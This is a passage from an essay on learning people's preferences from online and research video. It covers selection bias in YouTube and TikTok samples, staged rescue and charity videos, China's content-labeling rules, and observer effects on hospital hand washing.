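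Life priorities are the hardest to identify because no clip shows one. An observer has to infer them from many daily choices, so any error about the plan leads to errors about the priorities.

Videos of people restocking their cupboards show the same pattern in a single chore. *What watching people restock their cupboards tells us about aesthetics and authenticity* reports research on these videos and describes heavy editing and added sound meant to give viewers a pleasant tingle. A robot could learn to fill containers by watching a woman pour cereal into a clear plastic one, though it should ignore the added sound. It would have less reason to conclude that her household wants everything decanted and bought in bulk. Some commenters saw these habits as promoting overconsumption. Because the posts in the study mostly showed wives and mothers, a program could also conclude that women particularly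 want to do this work.

The ordering has exceptions. An actor whose script tells her to drink from a cup might lift an empty one, and then even her movement is unrealistic, because an empty cup is lighter and can't spill. Movements are trustworthy mainly when the immediate goal is real, which favors VLOG over Charades. An aspirational routine can also be evidence of a real aspiration. Someone who films herself getting up at seven may sincerely wish she usually did. But that wish is part of her private objective only if she would act on it with nobody watching, and we can't tell from the video whether she would.

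Vloggers also talk, so an observer could listen to their reasons. For *WhyAct*, Ignat, Castro and colleagues (2021) collected 1,077 clips from five YouTube channels and had paid annotators mark the reasons each vlogger mentioned or showed. In their main example, a vlogger might clean because company is coming, because she dislikes dirt, or because she wants to declutter or remove dirt. Removing dirt is an immediate goal, while disliking it is closer to a lasting preference. Cleaning because company is coming is an audience effect, and people freely admit to it.

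None of the four reasons is that she needed footage, though that may well have been true. A vlogger gives her reasons to the same viewers who influence her behavior, so the reasons can be part of the performance. The annotators agreed moderately well about which reasons the vloggers gave, but their agreement doesn't show whether those reasons were true. Even what vloggers say they are doing often doesn't match what is on screen. In the 2019 work on visible actions, Ignat and colleagues used software to extract 14,769 candidate actions from vloggers' transcripts, and annotators could see only 4,340 of them in the video. Many of the others were sentence fragments rather than actions, so the gap doesn't measure dishonesty.

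### Recording without a script or an online audience

Damen and colleagues collected video without a script or online viewers. For the original Epic-Kitchens, 32 unpaid volunteers wore a head camera during every visit to their own kitchens for three days. The "every visit" rule is underrated because it stops people from filming only their best mornings. The volunteers also had to be alone, which removed partners and flatmates as an audience but made the kitchens quieter than many usually are.

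Afterwards the volunteers watched their recordings, narrated what they had done and gave an overall goal for each one. They mentioned opening things more often than closing them. Damen and colleagues think this is because the narrator's attention had already moved on to the next goal. A script would have hidden this clue to what people wanted. The enlarged Epic-Kitchens has 100 hours of video from 37 people, and Ego4D has 3,670 hours from 931, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026).

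*HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller successor that gives more detail about plans and reasons. It contains 41 hours of video from nine home kitchens, again recorded over at least three days. The paper contrasts this footage with online recipe videos, which people usually trim to the crucial steps and often speed up. Of the recipe steps recorded, 93% have some preparation, such as fetching a tomato, washing it and finding a knife. The preparation took 54.5 seconds on average, compared with 78.2 seconds for the step itself, so a trimmed video can omit a large part of the work. Recipes took an average of 4 hours and 48 minutes from preparation to serving, and one took more than two days.

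The participants also explained how and why they did things, giving reasons for about a fifth of their 59,454 narrated actions. Perrett and colleagues turned these reasons into five-option multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini Pro chose the participant's own reason 43.2% of the time. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic and Visual Evidence for Efficient Long-Video Reasoning*, reached 75.4% with a system that writes a structured summary of the whole video and then looks up the relevant parts. Models are therefore getting much better at identifying the reasons people give for single actions, at least when the right one is on a list.

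Even here the researchers influenced the behavior. They gave participants kitchen scales and asked them to weigh their ingredients and log them in a nutrition app. The footage contains 283 weighing sequences averaging 18.9 seconds, or about an hour and a half in total. A program that learned cooking from HD-EPIC might overestimate how much people care about the weight of their food. This distortion is easy to correct because the paper describes the instruction, whereas vloggers seldom publish what their sponsors asked for.

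Longer recordings are needed to show people's plans and priorities, and some newer projects provide them. The participants in one dataset behind *Unique Lives, Shared World* (2025) each recorded at least 30 hours in a week, with no instructions about what to do. *EgoMonth* (2026) follows 20 people for between 20 and 120 days, long enough to show habits. But its 301 hours average about 15 per person, less than 5% of waking life even over 20 days, so the choice of which half hours to record matters again.

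Even in long recordings, participants may be following someone else's plans. In *EgoLife*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six people live together for a week and record about eight hours a day with camera glasses, but the project had brought them together to prepare an Earth Day celebration. In *TeleEgo* (2025), five participants recorded three days of shopping, cooking and games from a set of predefined scenarios. In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), more than 12,000 contributors recorded named but unscripted tasks in their own homes and workplaces, so they chose how to do each task, but its immediate goal was set in advance.

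Robotics researchers often don't need the plans. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) turned Ego4D, Epic-Kitchens and two other collections into a million short training episodes. Their software cuts a video wherever a hand's speed reaches a local minimum, on the theory that people slow down as they switch actions. A language model then writes an instruction for each clip. The clips average 26 frames, so short that a morning routine performed for an audience looks much like a sincere one. The robot therefore learns neither the vlogger's false plan nor the Epic-Kitchens volunteers' real ones.

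Everyone in these projects knew about the camera, and none of the projects compares filmed people with the same people unfilmed. *EgoTools* (2026) does allow a comparison of scripted and freer behavior. In about 100 hours of tool use, some participants followed a prescribed sequence of tasks, while others got only a broad topic or goal and chose their own approach. A researcher could use the two sets to measure how much less people search, hesitate and switch between tasks when someone else writes the plan.

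## Random samples of YouTube and TikTok

Random samples of YouTube suggest that people upload many boring videos even though almost nobody watches them. The site holds billions of these videos, which researchers overlooked for years because the usual ways of finding videos lead to popular ones. Sigurdsson and colleagues had expected few such uploads, arguing that people have little reason to post boring videos because nobody watches them.

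### Guessing addresses

McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, got around this problem by guessing web addresses. Every YouTube video has an identifier of 11 characters. Each of the first ten can take 64 values and the last can take 16, which gives:

64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 18.4 quintillion possible identifiers

YouTube appears to assign video identifiers at random, so a guess is as likely to find an unwatched birthday clip as a hit song. Almost every guess matches no video. Zuckerman (2023), in *How big is YouTube?*, describes shortcuts that let the team test about 32,000 identifiers with each search. One shortcut relied on YouTube's search engine ignoring capitalization. Even so, only about one search in 50,000 found a video.

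Those figures can also be used to estimate the number of videos on YouTube. Finding one video per 50,000 searches, with 32,000 identifiers per search, means there is about one video per 1.6 billion identifiers. Dividing the 18.4 quintillion possible identifiers by 1.6 billion gives about 11.5 billion videos. These inputs are rounded, and the team's own estimate at the time was 13.3 billion. When YouTube announced in 2025 that people had uploaded "over 20 billion" videos, the researchers ran their scripts again the next day and got a similar figure of 19.4 billion, counting only public videos.

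The first sample took months to collect and contained just over 10,000 videos. The team used it to test a quicker method from 2011, which searches for identifiers containing a hyphen and takes only a few hours. The two methods gave similar results. The quicker one supplies the data for TubeStats, a public website of YouTube statistics that Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) describe in *TubeStats and TokStats*.

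The same paper extends random sampling to TikTok, whose identifiers are more orderly. Written in binary, a TikTok identifier has 64 digits, and the first 32 record the second when the user created the post. The researchers can hold some of the other digits fixed. They pick a random second in TikTok's history, try tens of thousands of endings for it, and move on to another second. Collecting a sample this way still takes months.

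### Few viewers, few appeals to them

Zuckerman put the median YouTube video at 39 views. According to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, 13% of the videos in the first sample, from 2022, had more than 1,000 views. Of those videos, 72.6% had no comments and 4.9% had no views. By June 2024, the median was 41 views. In a TubeStats sample that appears to date from the same month, a video with 150 views was in the 68th percentile.

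The videos people watch on YouTube are very different from a random sample of the site. In the first sample of about 10,000 videos, the 16 most popular had more than half of all the views. Someone who judges the site by what people watch is therefore mostly judging a tiny group of successful videos.

*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly every post still available from one hour of April 10, 2024, more than five million posts. The mean view count was 2,533, but a few hits can raise a mean enormously, and the most common count was about 100. Just over half of the posts had no comments. Ordinary TikTok posts may reach somewhat more people than ordinary YouTube videos, though TikTok's most common count and YouTube's median aren't directly comparable.

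View counts reveal little about what is in the videos, so the YouTube team also watched about a thousand of them. Nearly 30% were about video games, including many recordings of friends playing together with their microphones on. Others were class lectures, homework assignments and religious services. One was a condo board meeting, apparently posted for a resident who had missed it. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) also mentions family birthdays, messages to friends, an advertisement for a used BMW and a view of a living room window with someone announcing that it is snowing.

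The team's draft questions for coders covered money-making and editing choices, but Zuckerman and McGrady found these mostly irrelevant because so little of the footage was professional. TechSpot's *YouTube by the numbers* reports that 38% of the team's sample showed signs of editing and 14% had a professional set or background. RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* reports that under 4% contained a call to action, such as a request to subscribe, and 0.21% were monetized in any way.

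That last pair of figures is the best evidence here against the idea that most online video is made to win over strangers. A vlogger who wants a following has good reason to ask for one, and more than 96% of videos contain no such request. The presence or absence of editing is weaker evidence of the intended audience. A grandfather may trim a birthday clip before sending it to the family, and someone may rehearse a dance for an hour and post the only good take uncut.

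### Small audiences and failed performances

A small audience can still influence behavior. A child who sings for her grandmother on video does so because her grandmother will see it, and she might want her grandmother's approval as much as other performers want advertising money. But a grandmother rewards different behavior than a large audience does. She probably doesn't require a spotless kitchen, and she knows the child well enough to notice if the child is acting out of character.

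Hindi videos offer a clue that such audiences are common. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) compared random samples of videos in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. The Hindi sample had the largest share of videos with zero or one view, but the smallest share with zero or one like. This would be odd if the viewers were strangers, but it makes more sense if many of the videos go to a few relatives who nearly always like them. The researchers are testing that explanation by watching videos and interviewing people.

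A video with few views may still have been performed for an audience. In *There are 14 billion videos on YouTube*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, McGrady says that some obscure uploaders copy the conventions of popular creators and are trying to join them. An aspiring influencer with 12 views may have tidied her bedroom as carefully as one with 12 million, because she was preparing for the audience she hoped to get, which the view count doesn't measure.

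Other metadata can't establish the motive either. Steel and colleagues found 14% more TikTok posts in the first second of each minute than expected, which suggests scheduling software or bots. Those posts also used more hashtags meant to reach a wide audience. These patterns identify a few people who planned for viewers, but someone who posts later in the minute may have planned just as carefully. Human coders can see more, but they are also guessing. McGrady recalls videos whose makers seemed to be fumbling with their phones and may not have known that they were uploading anything.

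The samples support the claim that most YouTube uploads don't look like attempts to attract a large audience. They don't support the broader claim that most online video is made with no audience in mind, because TikTok's largest topic cluster shows people talking directly to the camera, plainly addressing someone.

### How a training set becomes less ordinary than the site

Even if most uploads are ordinary, a model trained on YouTube may still learn from a lot of performance, because few developers train on a random sample. Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026), in *TUBE-CENSUS*, explain that collecting links from social media favors popular videos, and that following YouTube's recommendations shows what the system recommends rather than what the site contains. Zuckerman notes that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, which make up about 4% of the total. Search has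 a similar bias, and even VLOG, which was meant to capture ordinary actions, started from search results.

Developers then add filters of their own. HowTo100M is a widely used collection of about 1.2 million instructional videos, published in 2019 by Antoine Miech and colleagues. They searched YouTube for tasks listed on the website WikiHow, kept at most the top 200 results for each search, and dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, which they considered often poor or amateurish. The median YouTube video has 41 views and the 68th percentile is 150, so a 100-view minimum would remove between half and two-thirds of YouTube. It probably removed a smaller share of HowTo100M's candidates, because those had already ranked well in a search.

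In a newer example, NVIDIA used no popularity rule to select video for its Cosmos models, which simulate physical scenes for robots and vehicles. It started in 2025 with about 20 million hours of video and removed video game footage, static clips, clips with abrupt hand-held camera movement, and clips that scored badly on picture quality or aesthetics. These choices are sensible for a model that has to produce realistic video. But TechSpot reports shaky camerawork in more than half of random YouTube videos, so a filter of this kind would remove a lot of home footage and tend to keep video shot on a tripod.

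A sample filtered by popularity will overrepresent performed videos only if they get more views than others. They probably do, but none of these samples measures this. *YouTube Apparatus*, a study of political channels over more than 15 years, argues that creators adapt their videos to an audience whose reactions the site constantly measures. If they adapt successfully, adapted videos will be overrepresented among those that pass a view threshold.

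### The arithmetic of a rare act

In the bed example, uneven uploading turned a 50% habit into 90% of the footage. It can also make a rare act look common. Suppose people put fresh flowers on the breakfast table on 1% of mornings, and a morning with flowers is 50 times likelier to end up online. Out of 10,000 mornings, 100 have flowers and 9,900 don't. If people upload half of the first group and 1% of the second, they post 50 videos with flowers and 99 without:

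share with flowers = 50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

Now suppose a view threshold keeps 60% of the flower videos and 20% of the others, and a quality filter then keeps half of the remaining flower videos and a quarter of the remaining others. All these rates are invented to show how modest filters combine.

| Stage | With flowers | Without flowers | Share with flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mornings | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
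| Uploaded | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Past the view threshold | 30 | about 20 | 60% |
| Past the quality filter | 15 | about 5 | 75% |

A breakfast with flowers is 50 times as likely to be uploaded as one without. Once uploaded, it is 3 times as likely to pass the view threshold, and then twice as likely to pass the quality filter. Together, these differences raise the odds of seeing flowers 300-fold. A household robot that treated the final collection as a record of normal mornings would conclude that three breakfasts in four need flowers.

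An observer who knows the ratios can also reverse the calculation, dividing the odds by 300 to recover the original 1%. Developers could measure their own filters' ratios by running a random sample through them and counting what passes. This test would take little work and would correct the last two rows of the table.

A random sample of YouTube wouldn't correct for people's choices about what to upload, because it contains no mornings that people kept to themselves. If 34% of uploaded mornings show flowers, and mornings with flowers are 5 times as likely to be uploaded as those without, the true rate is about 9%. If they are 500 times as likely, it is about 0.1%. The uploads fit both rates equally well, so researchers need to find out what people do and don't post, perhaps by asking volunteers to record every breakfast for a month and then choose which recordings to share.

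People also keep choosing what to show after they upload. Of about 12 million TikTok posts created during the hour that Steel and colleagues studied, users or the platform had deleted roughly 23% by the time of collection, and another 23% had become private. Even a nearly complete copy of the remaining posts leaves these out, and they may well include the ones that people thought made them look bad.

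Ordinary uploads have another weakness as training data for a household robot, because a random sample would contain a lot of video game footage and comparatively few people cooking or making beds. Searching for chores instead reintroduces the bias toward popular videos. A developer could avoid that bias by sampling at random and then using software to pick out the chores, but would have to process a huge number of irrelevant videos to get enough.

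### Videos meant for a small circle

A developer who collected obscure home videos would face a different objection, that the people who made them never expected this use. The research team raised it in *AI companies train language models on YouTube's archive* (The Conversation, June 2024), after The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Google had trained language models on YouTube videos. The team had found thousands of short personal videos with few views but many likes and comments, and inferred that they were meant for friends and family. YouTube makes uploads public by default, and some people may not realize this or may assume that nobody will find their videos.

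In a preliminary set of 250 videos, coders judged that nearly a fifth of those with a visible face included someone under 13. Steel and colleagues estimate that 18% of TikTok videos contain a child, with a range of 13% to 25%. US law restricts companies from collecting data from children under 13 without notice, and The Conversation article warns that any company that collects videos beyond YouTube's popular ones is probably including material that breaks this rule.

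One reader replied under Zuckerman's post that a public video is public. Zuckerman answered with the case of Justine Sacco, whose tweet, meant for a few followers, spread worldwide and ruined her life. Sacco was harmed by exposure, but a reward model that outputs a score for making a bed doesn't show anyone the bedroom it learned from. The objection to using such videos still has force, because the company copies and stores the video and its staff or contractors may watch it. The mother who posted it for three relatives did not meaningfully agree to any of that.

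The conflict is hard to avoid because the footage least affected by a public audience often comes from people who least expected strangers to watch it. Asking permission before they film would respect their wishes, but they might tidy up once they knew someone would be watching. Asking afterwards avoids that problem, and the BBC did this for an article about the team's work, embedding only videos whose creators had agreed. Zuckerman and McGrady think this may be the best practice, but they point out that many uploaders are impossible to reach and that English-speaking researchers may find it harder to get permission for Hindi videos. A collection built this way would leave out people who never replied and people who refused, quite possibly because their videos showed something like a messy kitchen.

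## Staged rescues and scripted skits presented as real

A fake rescue video, unlike a birthday clip made for a few relatives, shows an event staged for the camera. Someone puts an animal in danger, saves it and presents the rescue as a chance encounter. The people who make these videos get views, advertising money or donations from viewers who believe they are watching an act of kindness.

The Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition (SMACC), a group of animal protection organizations, studied 840 fake animal rescue videos, according to Tubefilter's *Fake animal rescues are still rampant on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, and Instagram* (2022). Asia for Animals' *Spot the Scam* (2024) summarizes a later study, for which SMACC collected 1,022 links in six weeks from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter/X. Cats appeared in 42% of those videos, more than a third showed an apparently abandoned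 animal, and 21% asked viewers for donations.

Asia for Animals reports 572,013,959 views for the whole collection, but a petition on The Petition Site gives that total for only 605 of the links. The average is therefore about 560,000 or 945,000 views per link. A few hits could account for much of that, but both averages are far above the median of 41 views for a random YouTube video. The collection can't show how common fake rescues are, because campaigners went looking for them. It does suggest that a developer who filters videos by popularity would keep many fake rescues.

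### Why the rescue points the wrong way

Suppose a program scores an animal in danger as 0 and a safe animal as 1. Trapping a safe puppy lowers the score by 1 and freeing it raises the score by 1, so doing both leaves the score unchanged. But the video starts after the puppy is trapped, so a program that has only the video adds a point for the rescue without subtracting one for the trapping. It would rank a person who traps and then frees ten puppies above a person who leaves ten puppies alone.

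The footage is just as misleading about the rescuer's motives. Imagine a woman who finds a trapped puppy when nobody is watching and gives up an hour, worth $20 to her, to free it. Sparing the puppy must be worth at least $20 to her. Now imagine that she trapped it herself to earn $200 from the video. She accepted its suffering for $200, so sparing it must be worth less than $200 to her. The same scene now sets a maximum on her concern for the animal instead of a minimum. Freeing the puppy doesn't establish a minimum, because she had to free it for the video to earn anything.

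Staging the rescue for at most $200 is damning, but doing it for more money would reveal less about her, and Euronews (2023) reports that popular videos can make thousands of euros. The staging also doesn't show that she wants the puppy to suffer. She would probably have left it alone without an audience, so her private attitude toward its suffering is closer to indifference than to cruelty.

In a fake rescue, even people's movements can be misleading, though they are usually reliable in a vlog. Asia for Animals describes creators who stick beans or seeds to a dog's fur and then pick them off as if they were ticks. In another video, someone spends 12 minutes failing to grasp what look like small snakes in a monkey's ears, apparently on purpose to prolong the scene. A reward model that measures progress by elapsed time would score the fumbling as steady progress.

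### Evidence from outside the frame

SMACC published a list of warning signs that a rescue video is staged. None of the accounts had a genuine animal organization behind it, 88.9% of the videos showed an encounter that was unlikely to be random, and 80.8% came from accounts with several similar posts. Other signs include the same animal turning up in different videos, no news of it afterwards, and a rescuer who delays helping. According to a checklist on Pressat, few people have time to set up several cameras in a real emergency.

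Much of this evidence lies outside the clip, in the account's other videos or in what happened before and after filming, but veterinarians also found some clues on screen. One puppy had its head stuck in a bottle that someone seemed to have cut to fit, and the syringe in the later scene at the vet's looked too large for a puppy. Vets also suspected that creators had drugged mother cats who lay wide-eyed and motionless while their kittens tried to feed. The drugging remains a suspicion, and the petition likewise describes the 1,022 links only as "what appears to be staged animal rescue content".

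The percentages describe only videos that SMACC had already judged to be fake, quite possibly by using the same signs, so they don't measure how well the signs work. To know how far to trust a sign, we also need to know how often it appears in genuine rescues. Suppose that 10% of rescue videos are fake, and that 88.9% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine ones look like unlikely encounters. Out of 1,000 videos, about 89 fakes and 180 genuine rescues would show this sign, so two-thirds of the videos showing it would be genuine. Videos from a charity that rescues dogs every week and films its work to raise money could easily show several of the signs.

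Nobody seems to have measured how often people or software err in telling staged videos from real ones. That would require a set of videos independently confirmed as staged or real, and only a few exist, because the police became involved.

### Acts of kindness that ended in court

In 2016, two livestreamers in southwestern China, Yang Jie and Liu Guobiao, broadcast themselves handing out cash to villagers in the poor mountain region of Liangshan. Afterward, they took back all but a small amount. Shine's *Police detain two for live-stream charity fraud in SW China* reports that the pair also took back most of the donated goods, including eggs and pencils.

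Police started investigating after another video appeared online of Yang posing with the money and then asking for it back. Gan's *Chinese live-streaming site shuts down accounts* reports that Kuaishou, a large livestreaming site, banned 21 accounts that showed supposed charity in the area. Yang had made 216,000 yuan (about $33,000) and Liu 194,000. Zang's *Two Chinese live stream anchors convicted of charity fraud* reports that a court sentenced them to three years in prison and that they did not appeal.

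Everything in the original broadcast had happened, including the handover of the banknotes, but the broadcast stopped before the part that showed what the two men wanted.

In a later case from Liangshan, a woman surnamed Axi, who had about 4 million followers, posed as an orphan raising her siblings alone. In more than 500 videos she wore tattered clothes, chopped wood and lived in a rundown house. Her parents were alive, and people had seen her well dressed at expensive venues. Sixth Tone's *In Sichuan, Influencers Jailed for Exploiting Rural Hardship* reports that a court convicted her and seven others, and that the "local" produce she sold came from a wholesale market. Watching more of her videos would only have made the story more convincing, because they all showed the same character.

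More footage from the same account can sometimes help reveal staging. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *“助农”外衣下的卖惨戏码* (2025) describes an account with over 2 million followers that showed destitute growers begging traders to buy their mangoes. Police noticed that the actors who played the growers in some videos played harsh fruit buyers in others. Facial recognition software could check an account's videos for actors who switch roles, and similar checks could look for reused animals.

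The donations and mango sales show that many viewers believed what they saw. We can't use them to estimate what share of staged videos viewers recognize as staged, because these cases reached the police after the deception had worked and made money. A staged quarrel that fools nobody, or fools people without costing them money, is unlikely to appear in court records.

Even the person who uploads a video may not know that parts of it are staged. In 2018 the engineer Mark Rober posted a popular video of package thieves opening a device that sprayed them with glitter. *Viral Glitter Bomb Creator Admits His Video Featured Some Fake Thieves* (Neto, 2018) reports that Rober had recruited helpers through friends and friends of friends, and offered to pay them. Rober later learned that the thieves who took two of the five packages were acting, and he cut about 90 seconds of reactions. If a website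 had asked him before he posted the video whether it contained acting, he might have answered no in good faith.

### Labels for acted content

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told platforms to have creators mark fictional or acted content. The instruction was part of a notice with 13 requirements for "self-media", which Cao (2023), in *Self-media accounts rule announced*, defines as accounts that publish news or information but are not run or approved by the government.

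Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, told creators to label staged videos prominently as fictional or dramatized (Deng, *TikTok's sister app in China moves to curb 'newsjacking'*). The English-language magazine *That's*, published in China, gives the suggested caption as "fictional dramatization, for entertainment only" and describes a menu where users can choose a declaration before posting.

Creators continued to post staged videos without labels. *Staged scenarios in short videos face scrutiny* (Jiang, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator began a three-month campaign in April 2025 whose targets included creators who impersonated food delivery workers to win sympathy. *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (Yang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the regulator complained that platforms labeled videos inconsistently, so fictional stories still went unmarked.

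In May 2026 the regulator made labeling compulsory before anyone can publish a short video. China Daily's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) lists the choices: fictional or dramatized content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion, and "no label required" for records of real events. The regulator had first tried the scheme on 12 platforms. China Daily's *每日一词* (2026), a vocabulary column, adds that platforms must also work through their older videos in batches.

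MLex's *China removes 241,000 mislabeled short videos in content-labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that by July 10, platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos for breaking the labeling rules, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and added or corrected labels on over 1.27 million videos. A translation of the regulator's notice on Webull gives examples of unlabeled fiction: a mother-in-law and daughter-in-law fighting, a hiker rescuing a wandering woman, and a single father delivering takeout with his baby, which shows that people were still playing delivery workers more than a year after the 2025 campaign.

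The totals show a lot of enforcement, but measuring how many creators comply would require knowing how many videos needed a label. They also cover every type of label, so they don't count staged videos separately.

YouTube took a narrower approach, announcing in March 2021 that it would ban fake rescues. Euronews cites the campaign group Lady Freethinker's finding that users had posted more than a hundred since then and that hundreds remained online. In *Animals on Social Media*, an RSPCA Australia podcast episode from May 2026, SMACC's Nicola O'Brien said that some of the biggest platforms still had lots of them. The ban doesn't cover staged family quarrels. It also gives developers no training data, because YouTube removes the fake rescues it finds and the rest look like any other videos.

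### What a training pipeline could do with the labels

With a reliable "fictional or dramatized" label, a developer could still use a skit to teach a robot movements, as with Charades, but exclude it when estimating people's priorities. However, the label applies to the whole video, so excluding Rober's original video would have discarded three real thefts along with the two staged ones.

Developers could also use labeled videos to train a detector for unlabeled ones. This is a standard problem called positive-unlabeled learning, in which some positive examples carry a label and everything else is a mixture. Suppose creators label a share c of acted videos, and whether they label one is random. Then for any type of video:

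share labeled = c × share acted

If c, the share of acted videos that carry the label, is 0.5 and 30% of office comedies carry the label, then 60% of office comedies are acted. A developer could estimate c by checking what share of videos already known to be acted carry a label.

The calculation fails if c, the share of staged videos that are labeled, differs between types of video, and it almost certainly does. A comedian loses little by admitting that a sketch is staged, but a fake rescuer who admits it loses the donations. The detector would therefore be worst at finding the videos that are most misleading about people's motives. Suppose half of all rescue videos are fake and only 2% of the fakes are labeled, so that 1% of rescue videos carry a label. A developer who applied c = 0.5 would conclude that 2% of rescue videos are fake, when the true figure is 50%.

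A missing label is weak evidence that a video is real. If a fifth of videos are acted and creators label a fifth of those, about 17% of the unlabeled videos are still acted, compared with 20% of all videos. In China, developers outside the platforms have a further difficulty because viewers can't see when a creator has chosen "no label required". A video whose creator declared it real therefore looks the same as an old one that nobody has reviewed. The platforms could share this information, but that wouldn't correct false declarations.

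A fiction label can also be wrong. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, argued in 2023 that the rules on false content were vague and that platforms would enforce them heavy-handedly to protect their business. It also noted that Chinese state media have used phrases from those rules, such as "distorting the facts", against accurate reporting. A platform under that pressure may prefer to label a true but awkward video as fiction. Such mislabeling matters more for videos of protests than for videos of people making beds.

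### What skits reveal about norms and audiences

Discarding staged videos would lose some useful information. A fake rescue works only because viewers think people should help animals in danger. A program that learned this norm from SMACC's 1,022 links would have learned something true, even though it would be wrong about the people performing the rescues. The fake charity in Liangshan is also good evidence that its viewers admired generosity.

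Openly fictional skits may be even better evidence of what people disapprove of, since the writer has to make the audience recognize bad behavior quickly. If the mother-in-law in a sketch reads her daughter-in-law's private messages and the commenters are furious, a program can learn that they consider this an intrusion, but not how often mothers-in-law do it. Conflict makes a better story than a peaceful dinner, so a program that counted events in skits would greatly overestimate how much families fight.

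Views are a weaker guide to what audiences value than the story or the comments, because people also watch things that disgust or anger them. Asia for Animals thinks some of the parasite videos are meant for fans of pimple popping, who may have no particular interest in the dog. Viewers who enjoy a rescue assume that the danger was real and that the rescuer didn't cause it. Most would presumably be appalled to learn that someone had trapped the puppy for them. A system that showed them more staged rescues because they had watched one would be giving them something they don't want.

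## Hospital hand washing and parents' speech, watched and unwatched

A nurse who cleans her hands in front of an inspector is treating a real patient, and her hands do end up clean, but she may be doing it for the inspector. Hospitals are a good place to find out how often that happens, because researchers there have counted hand cleaning many thousands of times, with and without a visible observer. These counts come close to measuring reactivity alone, because no scenes are staged and no uploaders choose which moments to show.

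### Matched observations in a Taiwanese hospital

The World Health Organization asks hospital staff to clean their hands at five moments: before touching a patient, before a sterile procedure, after possible contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching things near the patient. Each of these moments is called an opportunity, and compliance is the share of opportunities at which staff clean their hands.

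Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, analyzed 31,522 opportunities for hand hygiene from 15 months at a large teaching hospital in Kaohsiung. A group of 38 auditors, mostly nurses, openly observed 4,581 of them. A group of 93 students, mostly in medicine, covertly observed the other 26,941 while doing their normal hospital training. Both groups took nearly the same course and passed the same test on filmed scenes. The students couldn't take notes openly, so they memorized short codes, such as "14R" for someone using alcohol rub between one patient and the next.

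If the auditors mostly watched nurses while the students followed doctors on their rounds, a gap between the overt and covert totals might only reflect a difference between nurses and doctors. Wu and colleagues therefore paired each overt observation, where they could, with a covert one from the same occupation, department, type of location and shift.

This produced 3,047 pairs, and the main result is based on those rather than all 31,522 opportunities. Compliance was 78% under overt observation and 55% under covert observation. Matching made little difference, since the unmatched rates were 81% and 59%. The two observations in a pair could still involve different people and different patients. In 650 pairs, they also shared the reason for cleaning, and the gap was between 23 and 28 percentage points for four of the five reasons. For the fifth, cleaning after touching the patient's surroundings,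 the gap was under 2 points, but only 56 pairs fell into that group.

The overall gap does not show the large differences between groups. The last column of the table gives the audience's effect, calculated as in the bed example as the log-odds when watched minus the log-odds when unwatched.

| Group | Pairs | Overt | Covert | Gap in points | Audience term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 2,105 | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30 | 1.50 |
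| Physicians | 619 | 67.9% | 57.4% | 11 | 0.45 |
| Wards | 2,034 | 78.1% | 50.3% | 28 | 1.26 |
| Intensive care | 880 | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11 | 0.61 |
| Outpatient clinics | 133 | 64.7% | 24.1% | 41 | 1.75 |

Under covert observation, nurses and physicians cleaned their hands at about the same rate, with physicians slightly ahead. Anyone who saw only the overt audits would conclude that nurses care much more about clean hands than physicians do.

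### How much of the log-odds belongs to the audience

Across the whole matched sample, compliance was 78% when staff were openly watched (log-odds of 1.27) and 55% when they were not (0.20). The audience accounts for the difference of about 1.07. A program that learned from overt audits and ignored the auditors' presence would attribute all 1.27 to the staff's own preference, overestimating it about sixfold.

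Another estimate uses only the pairs in which the two people behaved differently. In 1,047 pairs the overtly observed person cleaned their hands and the covertly observed one didn't, and in 327 the reverse happened. The ratio is 3.2, and its natural logarithm is 1.16. This is a little higher than the 1.07 from the overall rates because averaging over groups with different habits tends to shrink a difference in log-odds.

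Subtracting 1.07 from an overt audit does not reliably give the private preference, even within one hospital. Applied to the overt rates in the table, this correction predicts unwatched compliance of 65% for nurses and 42% for physicians, but covert observers found 54% and 57%. The correction gets the average about right, but it places nurses 23 percentage points above physicians when they were actually 3 points below.

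In some places, an audience even reverses the preference one would infer from people's behavior. Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, fitted two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo with counters on the alcohol dispensers and an infrared camera system that detects when staff touch a patient or nearby equipment. In the second half of 2020, physicians from the unit who were off clinical duty also observed for up to 15 minutes a day and recorded 64.7% compliance. With no human observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3% compliance across 26,421 opportunities.

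The log-odds of staff cleaning their hands are +0.61 with an observer and −0.39 without one. Read naively, the first figure means that staff would rather clean their hands than not, and the second means that they would rather not. In this model, a negative value means only that, on an average occasion, the benefit staff saw in cleaning their hands didn't outweigh the few seconds it took, which needn't mean that anyone dislikes having clean hands.

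Human observation produced the 64.7% figure and sensors produced the 40.3%, so the two differ in measurement method as well as in whether anyone was watching. It is fairer to use the sensor figures for both conditions. The sensors recorded 70.6% while a physician was watching, which raises the audience term from 1.00 to about 1.27. Some dispensers in the unit had no counters, but this would have lowered the sensor figures in both conditions. Casaroto and colleagues didn't match the observed and unobserved periods as closely as the Taiwanese researchers did, and data from two rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic are limited support for a general claim.

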